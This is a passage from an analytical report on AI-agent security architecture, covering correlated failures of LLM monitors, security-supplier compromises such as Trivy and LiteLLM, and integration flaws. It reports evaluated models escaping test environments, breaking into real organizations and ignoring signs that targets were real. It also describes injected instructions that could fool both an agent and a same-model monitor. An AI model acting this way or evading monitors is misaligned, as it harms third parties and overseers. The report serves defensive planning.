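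The evidence on that trend is mixed, however. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming study, the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker models shared. The study left out the largest models, and solving programming problems is very different from judging an agent's actions. Mixing models did help, with groups of different models getting 44% of the possible benefit, compared with at most 27% for groups from one model. So a second vendor's model is probably better than a second copy of the same one, but it's a poor substitute for a different kind of check.

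Ghanem's explanation is that vendors train their models on much of the same public text and code, so the models learn similar patterns of what normal code looks like. Two products may be even more alike if both companies license the same model or adapt the same free one. IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for independent checking, covers the checker's technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies can be independent in all three ways and still run the same model.

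Buyers should therefore ask which model a monitoring product uses and whether the supplier will tell them when it changes. Yang had trouble finding out even in a controlled study. He requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an earlier version answered 50 of them, and in 36 of those the only sign was a log field naming the model. The version can make a large difference to how many harmful actions are missed. The newer Claude Sonnet in Yang's main test missed 95, while an older version in a later run missed 21, though the two runs also differed in other ways.

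An integrated product that confines an agent with an address list, gives it read-only tokens, and has a language model read its logs uses three different mechanisms, even though they come from one supplier. If one of them misses an attack, Yang's evidence suggests that the others are more likely to stop it than if the company had bought language-model monitors from three suppliers, because those monitors would all rely on the same mechanism.

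That comparison goes further than Yang does. He tested only pattern-matching rules and chat models, and says that his data can't show how other kinds of check would behave. Like the rules, a sandbox and a token check can't be persuaded to make an exception, so it seems reasonable to expect similar independence from them, but nobody has measured it. The comparison also covers only attacks that a layer examines and fails to recognize. A faulty update or a stolen administrator account can disable all of one supplier's mechanisms together. A second supplier helps against those failures in a way that a second mechanism from the same supplier does not.

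### When the monitor and the agent share a model

The closest overlap may be between an agent and a monitor that run on the same model. A company can easily end up with this arrangement, because once it has chosen a model for its coding agent, it already has an account, a contract and staff who know how to use that model.

Suppose the coding agent writes a login page with a security flaw because the flawed code fits the model's learned pattern for login pages. If the same model then reviews the page, it is likely to accept the code for the same reason. Ghanem describes this as a shared set of blind spots, in which a model tends not to flag the mistakes it tends to make. He adds that models have been found to favor their own writing when judging it.

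Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. If the monitor misses 10% of the flaws that engineers plant in the code but 30% of those the agent writes, the ratio is 3. If the agent introduces 20 flaws in a month, the company would expect two to get past the monitor, based on the planted flaws, but six would. A ratio of 1 would mean that the monitor is no worse at catching the agent's flaws than anyone else's.

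Ghanem reports no measurements of his own and says nobody has yet tested whether models fail together across building, defending and attacking software. The nearest evidence is from Nogueira and colleagues, who found that same-model groups did worse than mixed groups for all twelve models. Those groups contained programs rather than reviewers, so the result supports the direction of Ghanem's argument more than any particular ratio.

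In a deliberate attack, a hidden instruction that makes the agent upload a folder may also make a monitor approve the upload, if the monitor runs on the same model and reads the same text. An attacker could test wordings on a copy of the model beforehand, and would need only one that works on both. Showing the monitor only the proposed action, as Yang did with his judges, keeps it from reading the original instruction, but someone who controls the agent can still put persuasive text into the action itself.

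Switching the monitor to another company's model should help somewhat, but a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment should help more against the attacks it covers. The sandbox's address list stops the upload whether or not the monitor flags it, and a conventional code scanner looks for known kinds of flaw even in code that appears normal. Neither would detect a subtle change to the rules about which customers may see which records, so the company still needs a model or a person to read the edit.

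A human reviewer may not be independent of the monitor either. If she sees that the monitor has approved an edit before she reads it, she may read less carefully and start to miss the same problems the monitor misses. Ghanem suggests that reviewers record their own opinion before they see the monitor's verdict. He treats the size of the effect as an open question, but the precaution takes very little effort.

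### Testing a pair of layers

A company can measure how much its own layers overlap by running a few hundred actions it knows to be harmful through each layer separately and counting how many get past both. The layers have to run separately because, in normal use, the second layer never receives the actions the first has blocked, so the company can't tell which of those the second would have missed.

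If two layers are independent and each misses 10% of 300 harmful actions, about 3 actions should get past both. Fifteen or more would be strong evidence that the layers' misses overlap, and two of Yang's judges would produce about that many. Five would be inconclusive, since independent layers could easily produce that many by chance. Even if no actions got past both layers, the true rate of shared misses could still be as high as 1%. A test of this size can detect a second layer that adds almost nothing, but it is too small to prove that two layers are independent.

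The choice of test actions matters as much as the number. If most are easy, both layers will appear to perform very well, and the test will reveal few of the misses they share. Yang's rules and judges shared no misses on the 129 harmful actions in the collection used to tune the rules, but they shared misses on both of the other collections. The company should therefore include actions from the systems its agent actually uses, and have someone who knows both layers write some designed to get past both at once.

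## What happens when a security supplier is compromised?

Attackers who take over a monitoring tool's supplier and control its updates can act with the tool's permissions on every customer's machines. A company can test how often two of its layers miss the same attack, but that test doesn't cover this case, because the attack comes through one of the layers.

### Why attackers choose security suppliers

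Security products need unusual access to work. A tool that monitors a whole computer has to run with more privilege than the programs it monitors, which is why one faulty CrowdStrike file could crash 8.5 million machines in 2024. Identity tools hold credentials for other systems. Suppliers also send updates automatically because attackers keep changing their methods, and few customers inspect an update before it runs.

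Customers often exempt security and monitoring products from other checks. Antivirus programs sometimes block or slow these products by mistake, so suppliers publish lists of folders to exclude from scans. SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors networks, gave customers such a list before attackers put malicious code in Orion's updates in 2020.

A scanner that searches for security flaws is also useful to an attacker because it normally reads every file it can, so it is less likely to raise an alarm when it reads files full of passwords. A good monitoring tool might raise one if an accounting program suddenly began reading those files.

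### The Trivy compromise

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many organizations run it on their build servers, the machines that automatically test, package and publish each change to their code. A build server usually holds keys to cloud accounts, code repositories and the public stores where a company releases its software. Any program running on the server can probably read those keys.

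According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole a powerful access token in late February 2026 by exploiting a mistake in the settings of Trivy's build system. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and the later attacks to TeamPCP, a criminal group that specializes in attacking open-source security tools.

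Aqua disclosed the intrusion on March 1 and replaced its credentials but missed some. SOCRadar, citing Aqua's explanation, reports that Aqua also didn't replace them all at once, so the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. Microsoft (2026) also traces the March attack to access left over from the earlier incident.

On March 19, TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also took over 76 of the 77 version labels on an add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub, the largest site for storing and building code. These labels are pointers that anyone with the right permission can move, so a customer that had chosen an old, trusted version received the attackers' code without changing anything.

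The poisoned scanner copied the credentials it could find and sent them to the attackers. It also ran the normal scan, so customers got the report they expected.

Aqua says it contained the attack about three hours after it began, but that users of the GitHub add-on remained exposed until 05:40 the next morning, about nine hours after the containment. The attackers returned on March 22. They published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run software, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that anyone who downloaded the affected versions between the evening of March 19 and the early hours of March 23 may have lost cloud credentials and other keys.

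Aqua has found no sign that the attackers reached its commercial product, which includes its own copy of Trivy. It builds that product on separate systems that share no repositories, secrets or signing keys with the open-source project. It adds new Trivy code to the product only after a delay and a security review, and it never added the poisoned version.

### The spread to Checkmarx and LiteLLM

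Checkmarx, another security company, makes KICS, an open-source scanner that looks for dangerous settings in the files that describe a company's cloud systems. Checkmarx (2026) believes that credentials stolen through Trivy let the attackers into its GitHub repositories on March 19. It discovered the intrusion on March 23, after the attackers had published malicious versions of its tools.

According to Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*, KICS was exposed for just under four hours, and the repository came down shortly after a user reported the problem. The attack was also wider than Checkmarx first reported. Hartman (2026) found in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that the attackers had altered all 91 version labels of a second Checkmarx tool.

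Checkmarx, like Aqua, did not fully remove the attackers' access. On March 30, a week after Checkmarx discovered them, the attackers copied data from its repositories. On April 22 they used stored credentials to publish a second set of poisoned tools. They published a poisoned plugin on May 9, and Checkmarx thinks this too relied on access gained in March. Mandiant, the incident response company Checkmarx hired, found that the attackers never reached Checkmarx's hosted commercial service.

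LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to AI models from many suppliers. It controls which users may call which models and holds the keys to all of them. Trend Micro therefore describes such gateways as high-value collateral in supply-chain attacks, although it doesn't think the campaign set out to attack AI systems. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a version, so it installed the poisoned one.

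On March 24, two poisoned versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Dholakia and Jaff say in *Security Townhall Updates* that they were available for about 40 minutes. Accounts differ on whether LiteLLM's build system published them or the attackers uploaded them directly. SOCRadar thinks the accounts describe two stages of the same attack, in which the attackers stole a credential through Trivy and then used it to upload the files.

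Engineers discovered the attack because of a mistake in the attackers' code, which started so many processes that some machines ran out of memory. They traced the crashes to LiteLLM. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it specified exact versions of the software it included.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that LiteLLM rebuilt its release system within days, with isolated environments and stricter checks, but that this system built, signed and published another malicious version on October 21. A signature shows which company's system produced a file but not who controlled the system at the time, so customers who checked the signature would presumably have accepted the file. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with a method that doesn't need one.

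### Counting the exposed organizations

The best-known figures are the security company CloudSEK's estimate that the LiteLLM attack affected more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 build pipelines, reported in SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. The pipeline figure seems to be a count of files. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes Hudson Rock's separate analysis of an archive of 433,909 files. About 119,000 of these were copies of data from build servers, which Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 business domains.

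Most organizations on the list probably lost their data through Trivy, so the headlines were also wrong to blame LiteLLM. In August, SOCRadar examined 2,188 records, one for each organization, and found that 2,085 (95%) showed stolen data from before March 24, when the poisoned LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest data dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built the poisoned Trivy. KICS may account for some of the records from March 23.

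SOCRadar also suggests that 40 minutes on PyPI meant hundreds of thousands of automatic installations. But the 3.4 million downloads a day it reports average out to about 94,000 per 40 minutes, and some of those would have been of older, clean versions.

None of these figures counts confirmed victims. SOCRadar has high confidence in 56% of its matches, or about 1,200 organizations. Even a correct match shows only that the attackers held an organization's data, not that they used it. Login tokens were the most common type of credential, coming from 1,001 organizations, but many may have expired within hours. Other credentials can last for years, such as the AWS access keys that 321 organizations exposed and the OpenAI keys that 157 exposed.

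GitGuardian found 474 public repositories that had run the poisoned Trivy add-on. That count is a minimum, because GitGuardian could not see private repositories.

At least one loss was serious. The European Union's computer security team concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The losses may continue. TechRadar reports that in August the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found they still worked, although the organization concerned insisted it had replaced them.

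### Four earlier cases

Attackers have been reaching customers through security and monitoring suppliers for at least 15 years. The table compares the 2026 chain with four earlier cases.

| Case | What the supplier could reach | Customers affected | Who noticed | Did an independent layer limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA SecurID, 2011 | The secrets behind customers' login codes | About 40 million tokens in use; one attack on a customer that RSA confirmed | RSA, during the theft | Yes, the customer's own monitoring |
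| SolarWinds, 2020 | Servers that watched customers' whole networks | Up to 18,000 installed the update; attackers went further at about 100 companies and nine US agencies | FireEye, a customer | Yes, where a firewall blocked outgoing connections |
| Okta's support system, 2023 | Files that customers had sent with requests for help | 134, of which five had login sessions taken over | 1Password and BeyondTrust, both customers | Yes, customers' own access rules and monitoring |
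| BeyondTrust, 2024 | Remote control of customers' computers | 17, including the US Treasury | BeyondTrust | Little public evidence of one at the Treasury |
| Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM, 2026 | Credentials on build servers | About 2,200 to 2,500 potentially exposed | Trivy's team, a KICS user, and engineers investigating a crash | In part, through fixed versions and separate build systems |

RSA's SecurID tokens displayed a login code that changed about every minute. Each token calculated its codes from a secret value, and RSA kept copies of those values. In March 2011, thieves stole information about SecurID from RSA, and intruders later used it against the defense company Lockheed Martin. Lockheed later said that the intruder had logged in with a business partner's valid credentials, including a SecurID code, and that its analysts became suspicious when the supposed partner tried to reach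 data unrelated to his work. Monitoring still worked after the identity layer failed because it did not depend on that layer.

The SolarWinds attackers put malicious code in Orion updates between March and June 2020. Orion is network management software and not strictly a security product, but it had the same sort of access as one. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the attack in December after the attackers stole some of the tools it used to test customers' defenses.

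FireEye discovered the attack through a login check. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the television program *60 Minutes* that security staff noticed an employee with two phones registered to receive login codes. When they called him, he said the second phone wasn't his. FireEye's investigators then traced the intrusion back to Orion. If staff had treated the new phone as routine, the attackers might have gone undetected for many more months. The US Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in May 2020, but the investigation that followed didn't uncover the malicious update.

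A simple outer layer would also have helped. The US cybersecurity agency CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralized the malicious code. CISA had seen this stop the attackers on some networks, but added that some agencies could not operate that way.

Attackers entered the customer support system of Okta, which sells identity software, in late September 2023. Customers who asked for help often uploaded recordings of their browser activity, some of which contained live login sessions. The attackers could use those sessions without touching Okta's main product. 1Password and BeyondTrust both noticed intruders and told Okta, which took more than two weeks to find the source. BeyondTrust's own access rules had blocked the intruder's first attempt to open its administration page.

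Fourteen months later, BeyondTrust, which had caught another supplier's intruder, was itself compromised. Attackers stole a key to its hosted remote support service, which let them reset passwords and control customers' computers. BeyondTrust noticed suspicious activity on December 2, 2024, and told the Treasury on December 8. The Treasury told Congress that the attackers had reached some of its employees' workstations and unclassified documents.

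These cases are famous, so they aren't a fair sample. Independent layers may have stopped many attacks that never became public. Still, customers discovered two of the four earlier compromises using controls that the compromised supplier didn't run. A customer that buys identity and monitoring from one supplier may lose that independent check.

Customers can also protect themselves, without depending on the supplier, by delaying updates. The poisoned versions of Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM were available for between just under half an hour and a few days. A customer that pinned the exact contents of its tools and waited a week before accepting anything new would have avoided all of them. It would also have gone a week without urgent fixes, and the delay would not have helped against the SolarWinds attack, in which the poisoned updates went undetected for months.

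### One supplier or five

An invented example shows how the number of suppliers affects the risk. A company has assets worth $100 million, and each of its security suppliers has a 2% chance per year of a compromise that destroys everything the supplier can reach. With five suppliers that fail independently, the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

That is almost five times the chance with one supplier. The average loss depends on what each supplier can reach.

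| Invented arrangement | Chance of at least one compromise per year | Loss from one compromise | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier that can reach everything | 2% | $100 million | $2 million |
| Five suppliers that can each reach a separate fifth | 9.6% | $20 million | $2 million |
| Five suppliers that can each reach everything | 9.6% | $100 million | $10 million |

The last figure counts every compromise separately. If a second compromise in the same year could do no further damage, the average would be $9.6 million.

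One supplier and five limited suppliers cause the same average loss, but losses with the five are more frequent and usually smaller. The single supplier causes no loss in 98 years out of 100 and a total loss of $100 million in the other two. The five cause a loss about once a decade, usually of $20 million. A company that could survive losing $20 million but not $100 million should prefer the five.

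A team of three might reasonably prefer one supplier to five. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* advises anyone who ran an affected tool to treat every secret it could reach as exposed and replace them all immediately. Aqua and Checkmarx, both security companies, did not replace all of theirs at the first attempt. With five suppliers, the team would face this task about once every ten years instead of once every fifty. If it missed a key each time, the extra incidents would do more harm than the table suggests.

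The example also gives every supplier the same 2% chance of being compromised. A large supplier may spend more on its own security than five small ones, but it is a more valuable target because one break-in reaches all its customers. Nobody has good figures for either effect.

### Why the five are not independent

A compromise at one security supplier can lead to a compromise at another. In the 2026 chain, Checkmarx lost its credentials through Aqua's scanner. Both companies sell security scanning, and a customer might have used both to avoid depending on either. A buyer therefore shouldn't rely on calculations that assume suppliers fail independently, which put the chance of all five being compromised in the same year at about three in a billion.

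The campaign spread from one supplier to the next, and Datadog Security Labs found that each stage reused access or methods from the one before. By late April, Microsoft had seen it reach a command-line tool from the password manager Bitwarden. In less than six weeks, the attackers had compromised a vulnerability scanner, a configuration scanner, an AI gateway and a password tool. A company could easily have bought these from four suppliers and treated them as four separate risks.

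Other security suppliers may have been exposed too. SOCRadar's list of high-confidence matches includes Cisco, Zscaler and Amazon Web Services, though SOCRadar doesn't say that attackers entered any of the three. The matches suggest that many suppliers run the same free tools on their own build servers, where customers can't see them.

Choosing a different build service didn't offer much protection either, because Trivy ran on both GitHub's and GitLab's. Of the 1,156 organizations in SOCRadar's records with a known build service, 496 used GitHub's and 462 used GitLab's.

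Shared tools make a total loss more likely in the five-supplier example. Suppose a quarter of each supplier's 2% risk comes from one scanner that all five use, so that a poisoned version compromises all of them together. The average loss is still about $2 million, because each supplier is as likely to be compromised as before. But the chance of losing everything in one year rises from three in a billion to 0.5%, which is still lower than the 2% chance with a single supplier.

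Stolen credentials can also raise the average yearly loss. Suppose that the five suppliers have no shared scanner, but each compromise has a 10% chance of spreading to each of the other four. Each break-in then leads to 0.4 more on average, and the average yearly loss rises from $2 million to about $2.8 million. Under these assumptions, the company with five limited suppliers loses more per year on average than the company with one, though it is still less likely to lose everything.

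### The reach of each supplier

If every supplier is equally likely to be compromised, the average yearly loss is

chance of compromise × value of the assets × total reach

where total reach is the sum of the shares that each supplier can reach. It is 1 for a single supplier that reaches everything and also 1 for five that reach a fifth each. The number of suppliers doesn't appear in the formula.

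Suppose a company that wants to consolidate has five suppliers. Four can each reach 20% of its assets, and one can reach everything because someone once gave it administrator rights to save time. The average loss is $3.6 million a year. Limiting that supplier to its own 20% saves $1.6 million a year. Merging two of the other suppliers saves nothing, because the combined supplier can reach 40%.

Identity, sandboxing and monitoring are harder to divide than the example implies, since all three deal with the same agents and files. If a company uses three separate tools, each may be able to reach everything, which is the worst arrangement in the table. The company can still limit what each tool can do with that access, so that someone who takes over the identity tool can't also change the sandbox's list of permitted addresses.

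The suppliers in the 2026 chain had limited their own reach in a similar way, and this seems to have worked. At Aqua and Checkmarx, the attackers poisoned free public tools but didn't reach the main commercial products. LiteLLM's private enterprise release was also unaffected in October. These are the companies' own accounts, and criminals who want to reach many build servers may prefer to target free tools anyway. But separate systems and credentials could plausibly explain why a customer of Aqua's commercial platform was safer than a user of its free scanner.

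The company with the coding agent can do the same on its side. Microsoft recommends giving build servers the fewest permissions they need and fetching each secret only when a task requires it. Checkmarx recommends allowing outgoing connections only to a list of approved addresses. If the company's build server had held only a token that could read one storage folder for an hour, the poisoned Trivy could have stolen very little of lasting value, however many security suppliers the company had. Reducing each supplier's reach should therefore usually come before changing the number of suppliers.

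## Do failures start at the joins between tools or inside integrated products?

If supporters of integration are right, failures should start mainly where one company's tool connects to another's. Supporters of separate layers would expect the worst failures to start inside a product that many protections depend on. Both kinds have happened since 2023, often to companies with capable security staff, and some cases are hard to classify.

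### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its supplier, Salesloft, connects it to other products, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support messages. Each connection uses an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program act in another without a password. Salesloft therefore held tokens for hundreds of other companies' Salesforce accounts.

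According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from August 8 until at least August 18. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine, and the thefts did not involve a flaw in its core platform.

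The attackers targeted more than 700 Drift customers, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. Nearly 40 companies have said publicly that the attack involved them, and more than 20 of those sell security products.

One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The attackers copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on August 17. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys into their messages, so the break-in at a chatbot company exposed credentials belonging to Cloudflare's customers. Cloudflare (2025) found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

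The response was slow, as supporters of integration would predict. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on August 20, two days after the last theft Google dated. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned on August 23 that it was a victim. The attackers also used a token belonging to the security company Zscaler, which had stopped using Drift in July but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still needed it.

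A chatbot built into Salesforce would not have required an outside company to store these tokens, which is the best argument for integration in this case. But the attack began inside a supplier, and the connection only determined how far it spread.

Customers could also restrict the connection on their side. The attackers tried a stolen token on Okta and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits a Salesforce setting that accepts requests only from network addresses on the customer's list. Few companies had used this setting, because they have to find out every address that each supplier uses, and many products don't offer one like it. Okta also recommends tokens that work only for the program that requested them. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, attackers began stealing tokens in the same way from Gainsight, another Salesforce add-on, in late October 2025, and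 Okta again escaped.

Neither Drift nor Salesforce is a security tool, so the case is evidence about joins between tools in general. Stolen tokens that link security tools could do more harm than the Drift tokens, which mostly gave access to business records.

### A test environment connected to the internet

Before it releases its models, the AI developer Anthropic tests how well they can attack computer systems. Some of these tests run in environments built by outside partners. The model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access.

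In July 2026 Anthropic found that this had been false in some tests. Its models had reached the internet from environments built by one partner, Irregular, and broken into the systems of three real organizations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, including one at a security company.

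Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". On this account the fault was at a join, because Anthropic wrote the instructions, the partner built the environment, and neither checked that the two agreed. Anthropic's later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), places the misconfiguration inside the partner's environment, which makes it sound more like a fault in one supplier's product. Both descriptions can be true, because a wrong setting can persist when each side assumes the other has checked it.

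Monitoring could have limited the damage, but nobody was watching the tests as they ran. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 old test runs. The two affected organizations it could initially reach had not noticed anything either. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in another environment from the same partner.

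Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it revised that view, concluding that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that their targets were real, and that the worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The failure at the join was therefore necessary for the incidents, but a better-behaved model might have stopped at the first sign that its target was a real company.

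One team in charge of both the instructions and the network would probably have been less likely to make this mistake, but its models could still have escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. On July 21, in the disclosure that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI said this had happened to several of its models, which got out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a host of AI models and data. Anthropic's models, by contrast, used a path that was already open.

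### A consumer key that opened government mail

Microsoft runs both an email service, Exchange Online, and the identity system that controls who can read the mail. The identity system signs each login token with a secret key, and the mail service accepts any token with a valid signature. Someone who steals the key can therefore make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

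In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Investigators connect the group to the Chinese government.

The stolen key should have opened only consumer accounts, such as free personal mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US government and industry experts, explains why it also opened government mail. Microsoft had built its consumer identity system more than 20 years earlier and its business system later, with separate keys. Customers then asked for one place where their programs could look up the valid keys for both. Microsoft provided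 it, but did not adequately update the software meant to tell the two kinds of key apart. As a result, some applications, including mail, accepted either kind, and the stolen key could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

This failure happened at a join between two systems inside one company's product. The systems were built separately but shared a list of credentials, and the receiving software did not check which system a credential came from. Geer and colleagues had warned in 2003 that engineers are less careful with components that deal only with "friends", and this failure is a good example.

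The key was also still valid two years after Microsoft had planned to retire it. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand. In 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage, it stopped replacing them altogether for fear of causing another, which left it more exposed to a compromise. It also had no system to alert staff when a key was too old.

The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15. The next day it received warnings from "Big Yellow Taxi", an alert its own staff had written. The alert depended on a log of which messages people had opened, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive license. Microsoft had not noticed the theft on its own. It disabled the key on June 24.

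The case for separate layers is complicated by the fact that the State Department used a Microsoft log to catch an intruder who had defeated Microsoft's identity system. The forged tokens opened mailboxes but apparently gave no control over the log, so the monitoring kept working even though Microsoft supplied both systems. However, the people who wrote and read the alert worked for the customer. Customers without this premium log were much less likely to notice the intrusion.

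The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked, which suggests that a well-run integrated service might have avoided the theft. Integration explains the scale of the intrusion better than its cause. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key, so nobody can say whether the theft began at a join between tools.

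### Agent permissions that reached too far

Researchers found two cases on agent platforms where permissions were broader than customers might have expected. Neither report describes an actual attack.

Microsoft's Entra, the business identity system in the 2023 case, now also issues identities to AI agents. Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for managing them. According to Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, anyone with that role could also take over the identities of programs unrelated to agents. If one of those programs had administrator rights, the person could gain those rights too.

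Silverfort, which sells identity security, thinks this happened because Microsoft built agent identities on top of the older kind that programs use. A permission meant for the new kind also worked on the old one. About 99% of the organizations Silverfort examined had at least one program identity with powerful permissions, and slightly more than half already used agent identities. But few had assigned the new role, which limited the immediate danger, and an attacker would also have needed to control an account that held it.

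Silverfort reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it for every customer by April 9 without requiring them to install anything. The speed of the repair supports integration. By comparison, the Slammer worm spread in 2003 through a flaw that many owners had left unfixed for six months. But while customers waited for Microsoft, they could not find or repair the faulty boundary in its code themselves. They could only avoid assigning the role and watch for suspicious changes to program identities.

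In the other case, the starter toolkit for AWS's AgentCore can automatically create a role for a new agent when setting it up. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that the default role's permissions covered the whole AWS account. An attacker who took over one agent could read or alter the memory of the others, run code with their tools and download the software they were built from.

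Suppose the company with the coding agent also ran an agent that answered questions about salaries. If both had the default role, keeping them as separate agents would hardly restrict what either could access. A malicious instruction hidden in the code repository could then make the coding agent read the salary agent's past conversations.

Amazon replied that the automatic roles don't follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It added a similar warning to its documentation after Unit 42's report. This is a reasonable answer for customers that are large companies with cloud specialists. A small team is more likely to build a prototype with the toolkit, find that it works and put it into service unchanged. Integrated products appeal to such teams because they need less expert configuration, so an unsafe default removes part of the benefit.

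Unlike the Entra flaw, the AgentCore role was visible to customers, and they could replace it as soon as they read about it, so it is better evidence about defaults than about integration. Separate products can have bad defaults too, but here one automatic setting weakened the boundaries around memory, tools and software at the same time.

### The attack on Stryker

On March 11, 2026, an attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers wiped thousands of company devices through Microsoft Intune, the console that Stryker used to manage them. Companies need remote wiping so that administrators can erase laptops that employees lose.

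Official statements support most of this account. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) cited it in a warning about attackers who misuse legitimate device-management software. CISA advised companies to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping a device, but did not state that the attackers had wiped Stryker's devices. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe an attack on its internal Microsoft environment without mentioning Intune or wiping. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* gives the most specific account, but it is secondhand. It reports that preliminary analysis indicated that the attackers took over administrator accounts, created new ones with full powers and then sent the wipe commands.

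A group called Handala claimed responsibility. The US Justice Department attributes the website that carried the group's claims to Iran's intelligence ministry.

If these reports are correct, the console worked as designed, and the attackers needed only an administrator's authority, not a flaw in Intune or a faulty connection between two products. The console was a single point of compromise because it could erase the devices it protected.

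It's less clear that separate products would have helped. A device-management tool from another company could have wiped the same machines, and administrators might have logged in to it through the same Microsoft accounts. CISA's remedy, approval by a second administrator, is already available in Intune, so it doesn't require another supplier. A company that worries about delays could let one administrator wipe a single lost laptop and require a second to approve larger wipes.

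Separation did help elsewhere in Stryker. Its hospital communication products on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working. One of them, Vocera Ease, ran on Amazon's cloud but used Microsoft's Entra for logins, so it was only partly separate from Microsoft. Stryker says the attack did not reach the login component.

### Seams inside one product

Some failures start at joins inside an integrated product. Two of the four cases on integrated platforms, the Microsoft key and the Entra role, came from joins between older and newer parts of one supplier's system. In both, engineers had connected the parts for good reasons, but a credential or permission meant for one part then worked in the other.

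An integrated product can therefore shift management of a connection from the customer to the supplier. The supplier knows both sides of the connection and can repair it for every customer, but a design mistake also affects them all, and they can't inspect the code or add a check between the two sides. Okta could restrict where Drift's token worked because the connection ran between two companies and Salesforce offered a setting for it. Microsoft's customers had no comparable setting for the list of keys inside its identity system.

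| Case | Where the protection failed | What the customer could change | Which side it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Tokens that linked separate products | Where the tokens worked and how long they lasted, if the product allowed it | Integration, with credit to customers' own controls |
| Anthropic's tests | Network access that neither partner had checked | The network settings and the checks before each test | Integration, or at least one clear owner |
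| Microsoft signing key | A join between consumer and business identity systems | Its own alerts, if it paid for the log | Separate layers |
| Entra agent role | A join between agent and program identities | Who held the role | Separate layers for reach, integration for speed of repair |
| AgentCore default role | Permissions that the toolkit created | The whole role | Neither strongly; better defaults |
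| Stryker | Administrator accounts, according to reports | The number of people who must approve a wipe | Divided control, with one supplier or several |

Being able to configure the connection between two tools helps only if someone does it. Most Drift customers could have restricted their Salesforce tokens, since Salesforce supported this, but Okta's success was unusual enough to make news. A company that would never adjust such a setting may well be safer if a competent supplier manages the connection, though a company with Okta's staff gives up more by losing access to it.

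The amount of access each credential gave also matters. Drift's tokens opened only the accounts of companies that had connected Drift, and only within the permissions each customer had granted. The Microsoft key could open almost any mailbox on the service, including those of customers who had connected nothing. As far as anyone knows, the attackers who used the key chose to read mail at only 22 organizations. Drift therefore had more victims, but the Microsoft key looks far worse when measured by the number of accounts within reach.

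### Which failures become public

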